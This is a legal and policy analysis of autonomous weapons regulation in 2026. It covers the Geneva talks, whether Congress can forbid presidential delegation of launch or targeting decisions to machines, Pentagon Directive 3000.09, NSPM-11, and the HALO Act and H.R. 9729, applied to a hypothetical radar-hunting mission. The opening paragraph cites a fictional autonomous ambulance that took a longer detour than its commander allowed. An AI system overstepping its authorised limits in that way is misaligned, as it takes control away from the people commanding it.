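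To preserve consensus, the chair also deleted a paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, some delegations would not accept "shall", which they associated with treaties, and "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, which said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing among other things, regretted the loss and complained the next week that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute. France listed several missing elements, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits might have ruled out an armed version of Hepworth and colleagues' fictional ambulance, which took a longer detour than its commander had allowed.

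### Resistance to a treaty

At the preparatory meeting after the experts' session, governments were far apart on the next step. South Africa, Austria, Switzerland and Panama wanted negotiations, and Panama doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost.

Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that existing law applied fully to weapons with AI, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India accepted the experts' elements as a foundation but wanted further discussion. It warned against hindering legitimate research or stigmatising new technology, and pointed out that countries face different security conditions.

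The United States was more positive about the experts' work and praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and judgment. But it asked for a mandate of several years to clarify how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice, not for a binding treaty. Türkiye had already told the experts that their work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want the word "must" in the report to imply that the protocol's rules bind it as customary law.

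The Review Conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and others opposed such a mandate, according to a swissinfo report excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia also opposed binding rules, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument.

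The experts now have two years to draft the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026, and the campaigners had asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

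Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single government could block it. Other governments negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions this way. South Africa, India, Russia and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty.

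## Whether Congress can forbid a president to delegate to machines

The United States is unlikely to accept a binding treaty soon, so a rule that humans must choose targets would have to come from American law. A president could impose the rule by order, but a successor could revoke it. A statute would be harder to undo, though a president who disliked it might argue that Congress had no power to pass it. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, Deeks and Waxman (2023) set out each side's likely arguments in such a dispute over nuclear weapons, without deciding which side was right. Both are law professors who have held national security posts in government.

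### What the Constitution gives each side

Article II of the Constitution makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy of the United States" but does not list the powers that come with the title. Article I gives Congress specific powers to declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and make rules for governing the armed forces. The Justice Department acknowledged all these powers in *Presidential Authority to Permit Incursion Into Communist Sanctuaries*, its opinion on sending troops into Cambodia. Congress also controls federal spending.

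Congress can clearly refuse to buy a bomber, but it clearly cannot order a battalion to attack a particular hill. A law against letting machines choose targets falls between these cases because it is a general rule about weapons that also limits how commanders may fight.

### The executive's case

Defenders of presidential power often cite *Fleming v. Page*, an 1850 Supreme Court case about customs duties on goods from a Mexican port that American troops had occupied. The Court wrote that the president may direct the forces "placed by law at his command" and employ them "in the manner he may deem most effectual". If this power includes deciding whether a munition picks its own target, Congress cannot restrict that decision. But the passage also supports Congress's side, because Congress passes the laws that place forces at the president's command. The case also did not involve a limit on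 a weapon.

Administrations of both parties have argued that Congress cannot control some military decisions. As Deeks and Waxman recount, George W. Bush's Justice Department first made this argument about detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects, then partly retreated. The Obama and Trump administrations raised similar objections to limits on moving detainees out of Guantanamo.

The executive's main authority on the choice of commanders is *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The executive branch generally follows the office's opinions, but they do not bind courts. This one addressed a House bill that would have cut off funds for American troops under United Nations command. Walter Dellinger, who headed the office, concluded that the president alone may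 choose "the particular personnel" who exercise operational and tactical control. Congress may set the general framework of the military, he wrote, but may not decide who commands a mission. He pointed out that Woodrow Wilson had put American troops under a French general, Ferdinand Foch, in the First World War.

Dellinger called it "immaterial" that the bill worked through funding instead of a direct order, because Congress may not use money to reach an unconstitutional end. The bill let the president waive the ban by certifying that UN command served national security and sending Congress a report on eleven topics, but Dellinger said the waiver did not save the bill because Congress cannot attach conditions to a core presidential power. President Clinton had already vetoed a defence bill partly over a similar clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping*, and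 Congress dropped the clause from the version that became law, so the courts never had such a ban to review.

Deeks and Waxman expect the executive to extend this reasoning to machines. If a president may pick a French general, perhaps he may also pick software. The extension seems weak, because Dellinger was writing about people who hold command. A munition that selects radars as targets is more like equipment, and Congress decides what equipment the forces have. If the executive insists that the software is a delegate, it has to explain how a president can delegate to it. The main statute on presidential delegation lets him pass functions only to heads of departments and agencies and to officials who need Senate confirmation, which excludes software. But the statute also preserves any inherent right to delegate, so the executive could rely on that instead.

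### The 1981 opinion

Four days after a gunman shot President Reagan, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel examined which powers a disabled president could delegate. *Presidential Succession and Delegation in Case of Disability* (1981) lists seven functions that a president may not delegate, including granting pardons, signing or vetoing bills, and exercising the powers of commander in chief.

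The lawyers qualified the last of these. They wrote that a president may not delegate his "ultimate constitutional responsibilities" as commander in chief, but that he is not the only officer who may make military decisions in an emergency. He may make "formal or informal arrangements" with civilian and military subordinates so that the chain of command works quickly in a crisis. Eisenhower's advance instructions on nuclear weapons fit that description well.

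Both sides can therefore cite the same paragraph. Supporters of a ban can argue that a law barring software from making launch decisions enforces a limit the executive already accepts. They could also cite the U.S. Attorney General's *Participation of the Vice President in the Affairs of the Executive Branch* (1961), which concluded that a president may not transfer a duty requiring his individual judgment. Opponents can argue that a machine programmed in advance is just another arrangement for acting quickly.

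The wording favours the supporters, since the 1981 lawyers had human subordinates in mind. But an opponent could argue that a president who sets the conditions for a launch and orders a machine to fire when they are met has not delegated the decision, because he made it himself in advance. The lawyers thought a president might be able to make a delegation that took effect on a future event, such as his doctor certifying that he could not make a conscious decision. They warned against using this to get around the constitutional rules on succession.

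The opinion also addressed whether Congress may forbid delegation. A president can usually delegate a power that Congress gave him unless a statute forbids it expressly or by unmistakable implication. The Export Administration Act of 1979, for example, barred him from delegating his power to overrule certain decisions by cabinet secretaries. Deeks and Waxman read the opinion as conceding that Congress may impose such bans, but the lawyers noted that the question "has never been resolved in court". They advised obeying a clear ban "unless circumstances imperatively require delegation", an exception that a president facing incoming missiles would surely claim.

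### Congress's case

A good deal of history supports Congress's authority here. In 2008 the law professors David Barron and Marty Lederman published a long study of how Congress and presidents had divided control of military campaigns since the founding. Deeks and Waxman cite their work for the view that Congress probably has significant power over tactical and operational decisions, perhaps including nuclear launches. The limits of that power are unclear, partly because Congress has seldom wanted to use it.

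The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. The act is evidence that Congress helped decide from the beginning who held these weapons. It is weaker evidence for a launch ban, because the president could order the commission to hand weapons over whenever he thought national defence required it.

Congress also assigns military decisions to named officials. It has required the defense secretary's certification before troops leave South Korea or detainees leave Guantanamo. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA exsum*, a summary of its 2026 defense bill, describes a similar rule that would bar any change in wartime operational control of the combined American and South Korean command until the secretary certified that the change was in the national interest. That rule is close to what Dellinger considered unconstitutional,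 since it restricts who has operational control of troops and requires a certification first. An older executive-branch opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Filling the Vacancy Following the Death of the Secretary of War*, even expressed some doubt that a president could perform duties that Congress had given specifically to the secretary.

None of the laws that Deeks and Waxman reviewed required a president to make a military decision personally. Only one restricted the use of an existing weapon, anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed that limit before it changed what the military did. A ban on delegating military decisions to machines would have little direct precedent, perhaps only because earlier Congresses saw no need for one.

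### Barring development and barring use

Congress could avoid much of this argument by acting before a weapon exists. A ban on Pentagon spending to develop software that decides on nuclear launches would keep that software out of the president's forces, whereas a ban on spending to use it would limit what he may do with the forces he has. Deeks and Waxman think a development ban would probably be on stronger constitutional ground, because creating military forces is Congress's job.

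The executive branch has conceded much of this. Dellinger quoted Eisenhower's attorney general, Herbert Brownell, who accepted that Congress "may grant or withhold appropriations as it chooses". Supporters of use bans go further and argue that the power to refuse a weapon includes the lesser power to restrict it. William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer and later chief justice, rejected that inference in 1970. He seems right that it fails for some conditions. Congress could refuse to fund an army, but it could not fund one on condition that a senator lead it into battle. A general rule about a type of weapon takes much less power from the president than that condition would.

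In practice, Congress often decides what is in the nuclear arsenal. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 bill would authorise two new theatre-range weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The bill would also reinforce an existing ban on deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles or lowering their alert level. Because of the rule on alert levels, Congress arguably already regulates how the military operates its weapons as well as which ones it owns.

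But a development ban has to come early. Deeks and Waxman think that if the armed forces had already automated part of the launch process, a president might lawfully override a ban on using it in a few extreme cases, where obeying the ban would endanger the nation's survival. Engineers would find it hard to build a feature that worked only in those cases. It might also be hard to tell when development had begun, because software for early warning and war planning could supply many of the parts.

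### Nuclear launch

Most earlier proposals concerned whether a president may use nuclear weapons at all. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright tried to forbid their use without a declaration of war. Whitlark (2019) recalls this attempt in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* and urges caution about such laws. In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill (2021) rejects the idea that the Constitution itself treats nuclear weapons differently from other weapons, but wants Congress to write special rules for them. A ban on letting machines make launch decisions would restrict the president less than Fulbright's proposal, because he could still order any strike himself.

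The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), proposed by Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues, would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The bill defined meaningful control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. It covered retaliation as well as first strikes, and it never became law.

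Markey's bill would have restricted use, so Dellinger's reasoning counts against it, and its funding language would not change that. The strength of the objection depends on where the president's authority to launch comes from. If Congress has authorised a war and the president relies only on that authorisation, Congress could probably forbid him to delegate the decision. If missiles are heading for American cities, he would rely on his own constitutional power to defend the country, and his claim to choose the method would be stronger. This is a problem for supporters of a ban, because automation would also be most tempting when an attack leaves only minutes to respond.

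Supporters of a ban reply that it protects the president's command. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that launch decisions should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". This argument works well against delegation by anyone below the president. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026) describes armed services, commands and Pentagon offices competing for nuclear budgets and control. One of them might automate a step that no president had asked it to automate. The argument is less convincing if the president chose the machine, because the law would then overrule the president, whose command it was meant to protect.

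In the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress declared a national policy that using AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Those safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* claims that the provision, which the advocacy group helped to develop, ensures final authorisation stays under human control. But the text contains no prohibition, funding bar or penalty, and its heading calls it a "Sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion. A president who automated a launch decision would depart from the stated policy but probably would not break an enforceable rule. The provision also concerns how people carry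 out a president's decision and assumes that he has made one.

Several bills in 2026 would have gone further. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed followed in June with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put language close to the Coons-Reed bill into its fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

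| Measure | Rule on nuclear weapons | Covers choice of nuclear targets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey bill (2023) | No federal money for using an autonomous weapon system to launch without meaningful human control | Yes | None; it lapsed |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | No | Enacted, as a policy statement |
| Slotkin bill (March 2026) | Defense Department may not use AI to execute a launch or detonation | No | None unless enacted |
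| Coons-Reed bill (June 2026) | Defense secretary may not use AI or autonomy for the decision to launch | No | None unless enacted |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA | No AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate | No | None unless enacted |

The Coons-Reed bill restricts the defense secretary and does not mention the president in its nuclear clause. The 1981 lawyers thought that only an express or unmistakable ban stops a president from delegating, so a president could argue that the bill still allows him to do so. But the secretary's department would almost certainly have to build and run any such system, so the clause would still block the most likely ways of delegating to a machine. A ban on machine decisions leaves a larger gap, because it permits software that alerts the president to an attack and recommends a response.

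The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Senate Democrats blocked it in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Enacting the bill might not end the dispute. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has denied that Congress can limit its power through some provisions of the fiscal 2026 act. Deeks and Waxman expected that a president might sign a launch ban while reserving his constitutional powers.

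### The radar mission

Suppose Congress forbids conventional munitions from choosing their own targets, and the battalion commander wants to send her twenty munitions after radars anyway. Several of the arguments about nuclear weapons do not apply here. A ban would not protect the president's personal decision, because presidents do not choose which radars to hit and already delegate authority over such strikes to officers like her. A president also could not plausibly claim that the nation's survival depends on letting software pick these radars.

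The executive's argument about tactics is stronger for the radar mission, because how to attack a radar is a typical battlefield choice. Congress could answer that it is using its power to govern the armed forces to set a general rule in advance for a class of weapons. It has already used that power to make some conduct in battle a crime under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A law forbidding munitions to search one valley for one week would look much more like Congress running a battle. On balance, a general ban on use seems more likely to survive for the radar mission than for nuclear retaliation.

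Congress's position would be stronger still if the United States were not yet at war with the country that owned the radars, because the strike could start a war and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. In a later paper on delegating the start of a war to machines, Deeks urged Congress to pass laws ensuring strong oversight, according to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*.

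A development ban would be less useful for these munitions than for nuclear launch. American policy keeps a human involved in nuclear decisions, so Congress could still ban automated launchers before anyone builds one, but munitions like the Harpy are already on the market. Congress could refuse to buy munitions with an autonomous mode, but a manufacturer might be able to add one later through a software update. Congress would therefore still need to limit how the munitions are used.

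The Senate committee's bill would bar machines from making nuclear launch decisions but permit autonomous lethal force with "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's directive already uses that standard, and the radar mission could plausibly meet it, so the bill would not force the courts to settle any of these questions for that mission.

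## The Pentagon's directive and the bills to put human control into law

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the armed services and the combatant commands, but it is an internal policy of the Department of Defense, so its leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026. The same year, members of Congress proposed several laws that a defense secretary could not rewrite.

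### What the directive requires

Under the directive, weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this standard concerns broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate on its own, because the directive does not require a human to approve each engagement.

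The battalion commander can meet this standard before launch by choosing the area, the duration and the type of radar, even without knowing about the radar beside the farmhouse. A flexible standard makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea may need less human attention than a weapon that searches for targets over villages. But the directive sets no minimum, and its glossary defines minor terms such as "operating state" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The officials who review each weapon have to decide how much human judgment is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the reissued directive left key terms ambiguous.

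Other, more concrete rules in the directive require the Army to test the munitions against an enemy who adapts, and to give operators clear procedures for switching functions off. None of these rules requires a data link that works throughout the flight. The directive lists jamming among the possible causes of "failure", but designers only have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

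### Senior review

The directive's strongest safeguard is a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

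Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has gone through realistic tests and a full legal review, that its operators have adequate training, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

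The twenty munitions would need both approvals, even if they also had a mode in which an operator taps each target on a tablet. If the Army later adapted the seekers to find fuel lorries as well as radars, it would probably need both approvals again, because an approval does not cover a version with substantially different targets. Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon without the approval required for that use or change, so an officer in the field may not switch on an autonomous mode that the reviewers never saw.

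In smaller programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of early work before senior officials review the weapon. Fielding means operational use, so a prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it to war, but not if the unit flies it in an exercise or experiment.

The officials also approve a type of weapon, not individual missions. Once they approve the munitions, the directive does not require the battalion commander to tell anyone in Washington where or when she launches them. Any such requirement would have to come from her rules of engagement.

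### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not need the senior review. Neither do autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a device that jams drones. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

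The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is worded more loosely because it does not mention sudden or massed attacks. If American reconnaissance drones were flying over the ten-kilometre box, the enemy's radars would threaten them. Since a radar is equipment, a determined lawyer could describe the radar hunt as defence of the drones. That description would be hard to sustain over a jammed area, because the exemption applies only to weapons whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

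The directive also lets any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The separate rules on design and testing still apply under a waiver, but the review in which senior officials outside the programme check compliance with them does not take place. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version of the directive for keeping waivers.

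Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to a summary in the AGORA database. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. Because the notice can come a month after the waiver, the weapon may already be in use when the committees learn of the waiver.

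Even without a waiver, the reviews depend on how well programmes follow the department's policies on AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten AI projects and six related guidelines from 2021. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The directive requires such monitoring before fielding for autonomous weapons that go through senior review.

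The survey covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey cannot show how often weapons fall short. The GAO also found that the office that helps teach these guidelines received authority in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The rewrite followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute helped prompt the bills in Congress by raising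 the question of whether the law, rather than a supplier's contract, should limit fully autonomous weapons.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The update should ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that its systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

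The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority. Read literally, this excludes machines from the chain, so a commander could use the munitions but not treat them as subordinates. However, the phrase may have more to do with suppliers, because the same memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company could interfere with the chain of command by switching off the munitions' software, just as the software could by ignoring orders.

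The memorandum does not direct Hegseth to keep or drop the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." Its section on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but not for the choice of targets.

Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a quick rewrite would weaken testing and human judgment. In a 12 June letter to Hegseth, he asked six questions and requested answers within two weeks (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including deaths caused by an AI system's targeting recommendations, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm. He also asked whether the department had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

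Gallego's most original concern was that an enemy might cause an accident on purpose. If the battalion commander's munitions were flying from an allied country, the enemy might fool one into attacking a civilian radar there. The ally might then close its bases and airspace to American forces, which would hurt those forces far more than losing one munition. This risk gives commanders a practical reason to want thorough testing, whatever they think of the ethics. But none of the six questions is about whether a person would have to choose each target.

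Hegseth's deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but no revision of the 2023 directive seems to have become public by late November. He may have signed a new version without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, so some rules could stay secret.

The delay matters because the armed services have not waited. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review. If those weapons select their own targets, they will need senior review under whichever version of the directive is in force at the time.

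### The HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697) would turn much of the directive into law and add stricter rules. In the draft Schiff posted, the same senior officials would review weapons before development and fielding. The exemptions are nearly the same, but a supervised defensive weapon would need a review if it covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The draft has no waiver for urgent military need.

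The defense secretary would have to ensure that a designated commander is accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", however much of the targeting the AI did. That commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the target data, the software's decision logic and the operator's actions. These records would help investigators after an attack on the wrong radar.

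The HALO Act would require each weapon to stay within a designated time, area and set of potential targets, which software could not widen without explicit human authorisation. The battalion commander's orders already contain all three limits. The bill would stop a munition from leaving the ten-kilometre box to pursue a radar, as an armed version of Hepworth and colleagues' ambulance might.

The rule on lost communications is less clear. If the link fails, a weapon on an uncrewed platform may not select and engage individual targets, target groups, "or general classes or specific types of targets that have not been previously selected" by an authorised operator. The wording permits two readings. Under the stricter one, a person must have picked the specific radar before the link failed. The munitions would then have to stop attacking newly discovered radars as soon as jamming began, and the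 mission would lose most of its purpose. Under the looser one, a person need only have picked the type of target. The commander did that before launch, so the munitions could carry on. The Pentagon would have a strong reason to prefer this reading.

Other parts of the bill are loosely drafted too. It applies only to weapons that use AI, whereas the directive covers autonomous weapons of any kind. A manufacturer could argue that a seeker that compares radar signals with a fixed list is not AI, but a court might read the bill's definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 law, broadly. Another clause exempts defences against incoming missiles and rockets when there is no time for a human to authorise each interception and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury. It also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as exempt, though the exemption is presumably meant for defences against them. A loitering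 munition is an unmanned aircraft, but the conditions on time and injury should prevent the exemption from covering one used offensively to hunt radars.

The HALO Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would then have another 180 days to review the weapons it already uses. The secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any weapon he could not certify as compliant. Yet he would also have to send Congress a plan that includes a justification, "if any, for continued use of the system pending remediation". A separate clause requires reports every six months that justify keeping non-compliant weapons in service. These clauses could work as an informal waiver, because Pentagon lawyers would probably argue that Congress would not ask for a justification of something it had banned. The bill does not cut off funds, so if the secretary kept using non-compliant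 weapons, Congress would have to rely on the reports or pass another law.

### One commander for every engagement

The bill defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command who exercises operational or administrative command authority over the weapon. The battalion commander would not be the designated commander for the twenty munitions, because brigade and division commanders outrank her and also have authority over her weapons. On a literal reading, the combatant commander above them would be the designated commander for every such weapon in his region.

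He could not judge each engagement. If his forces flew thirty missions like this one in a day, with twenty munitions each, they could make 600 strikes, and approving them at two minutes each would take him twenty hours. He would also know less about the farmhouse than the battalion's own staff.

The phrase "class of engagements" could let the combatant commander approve many attacks at once, such as all those on a certain type of radar in open country during the next month, and accept responsibility for all of them. The designation would make him answerable for an attack on the radar beside the farmhouse, but he would have no part in choosing that target, because his "judgment" about it would be a decision he made weeks earlier about radars in general.

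A second difficulty with the definition is that operational and administrative authority can belong to different officers. A combatant commander directs the battalion's operations, while the Army handles much of its administration. If two generals of equal rank each had one type of authority, the bill would not specify which was the designated commander.

A better definition would name the officer who authorises the particular attack, the battalion commander, who can study the map and decide whether to launch. Placing responsibility higher has some merit, because senior officers approve the general rules under which battalions fight, and a law that named only the most junior person involved might encourage them to blame her when those rules failed. But a definition that named the commander could still hold her superiors responsible for the orders they gave her.

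### H.R. 9729

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729) is much shorter. The draft that Beyer posted in July would make any use of force with an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" subject to "human command responsibility". The Pentagon would have to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending that use of force. These rules would add to the directive, not replace it.

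The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever somebody decides to use such a system with the intention of killing. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough, so the battalion commander could oversee the launch and let the munitions choose every radar. The requirement might not even apply to her, since she could argue that she intended to destroy equipment and not to kill the crew, even if the strike killed them. The directive also distinguishes attacks on equipment from attacks on people.

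Beyer's strongest rule would last for five years after enactment. It would require a commander or operator to verify "any target" with a secondary source or data that did not come exclusively from AI, whether or not the purpose was lethal. In the semi-autonomous version of the mission, an operator could compare the munition's alert with a drone's video before approving the attack. But an autonomous munition might find a radar that nobody knew about, and nobody could check it if the area were jammed. If "any target" means each radar, the commander would have to limit the mission to radars that her staff had already confirmed.

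She might answer that her target is a type of radar, and that an intelligence report has confirmed one is in the box. This argument could succeed because the bill does not define "target". The bill also gives no reason for ending the check after five years. Perhaps Beyer expects AI to become more reliable, but the bill does not require the Pentagon to show that it has.

The only exception is for missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons aimed at the United States or its forces, where waiting for approval could be fatal. The exception would not cover the radar mission. A year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to report how much the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give both supporters and opponents some evidence of their drawbacks.

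The table applies the directive and the two bills to the radar mission.

| Issue | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act | H.R. 9729 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the attack | People who authorise, direct or operate the munitions must take appropriate care | A designated commander, probably the combatant commander | Each person who authorises, supervises or ends the use of force |
| Human role in choosing a radar | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which the commander can exercise before launch | The designated commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Oversight is enough, but for five years a person must verify "any target" |
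| Time, area and targets | The munitions must keep to the time, area and other limits that the commander intends | The munitions must keep to a set time, area and set of targets, which software may not widen | No limits of its own |
| Jamming cuts the link | The munitions may continue within their limits | The munitions may attack only what an operator selected earlier, which may or may not include a whole type of radar | No specific rule, but nobody could verify a newly found radar |
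| Senior review | Before development and before fielding | The same, by law | No new review |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary may waive the review for urgent need | None, though the secretary may offer a justification for continued use | None |
| Ban on delegating the choice to a machine | None | None stated | None stated |

### The armed services committees' versions

Schiff's and Beyer's bills would have to pass on their own or as part of a larger law. The Senate and House armed services committees had a more direct way to legislate, because they write the annual NDAA.

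The Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, adds the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" to the directive's standard of judgment. This would change little for the radar mission, because the commander or a superior is already responsible for the result. The main benefit would be that a future defense secretary could not drop the standard by signing a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also adopted a proposal from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. The association found the rest of the bill largely supportive of the Pentagon's plans to use more generative AI and AI agents.

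The House committee's bill takes a lighter approach. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but the executive branch would still write the rules. The bill would also extend the directive to AI used in mission planning. That could matter because the battalion commander controls an autonomous mission mainly by choosing its objective, area, duration and type of target. If planning software proposed all four and she accepted them in a hurry, AI would have shaped her decisions as well as making those left to the machine.

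### Responsibility without a ban on delegation

None of these texts expressly makes authority over lethal force non-delegable. Beyer's "human command responsibility" and the Senate committee's "ultimate human responsibility" both make a person answerable for an attack, as the responsibility rule does. The radar mission can meet that requirement even though software picks every target.

The HALO Act comes closer, because its designated commander "shall exercise" discretion, judgment and control. Supporters could argue that a duty to exercise judgment implies a duty not to hand it to software. But the bill's use of "ultimate" weakens this argument, because a commander who sets the limits, can change them and decides whether to launch arguably has ultimate control even if a munition makes the last choice. The bill also requires the Pentagon to set up the same chain of command for these weapons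 as for others. A captain therefore could not use an autonomous weapon for a strike that only a brigade commander may approve.

Drafters have explicitly forbidden delegation elsewhere. By definition, combatant command cannot be delegated. NSPM-11 lets agency heads grant exceptions to its rules on contractors, but they must report each one to the White House in writing, "without designee". Neither the HALO Act nor H.R. 9729 has a comparable phrase about lethal force. That omission would count against reading the bills as forbidding delegation if courts applied the test in the 1981 opinion on presidential powers, under which only a clear ban prevents delegation.

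On its stricter reading, the HALO Act's rule on lost communications would bar a machine from choosing a particular target, but only after the link had failed. While the link worked, a munition could select a radar and attack it under supervision. The operator would have the chance to abort, but software would still decide whenever the operator was slow or distracted. Beyer's target check could impose a similar limit whether or not the link worked, but it would expire.

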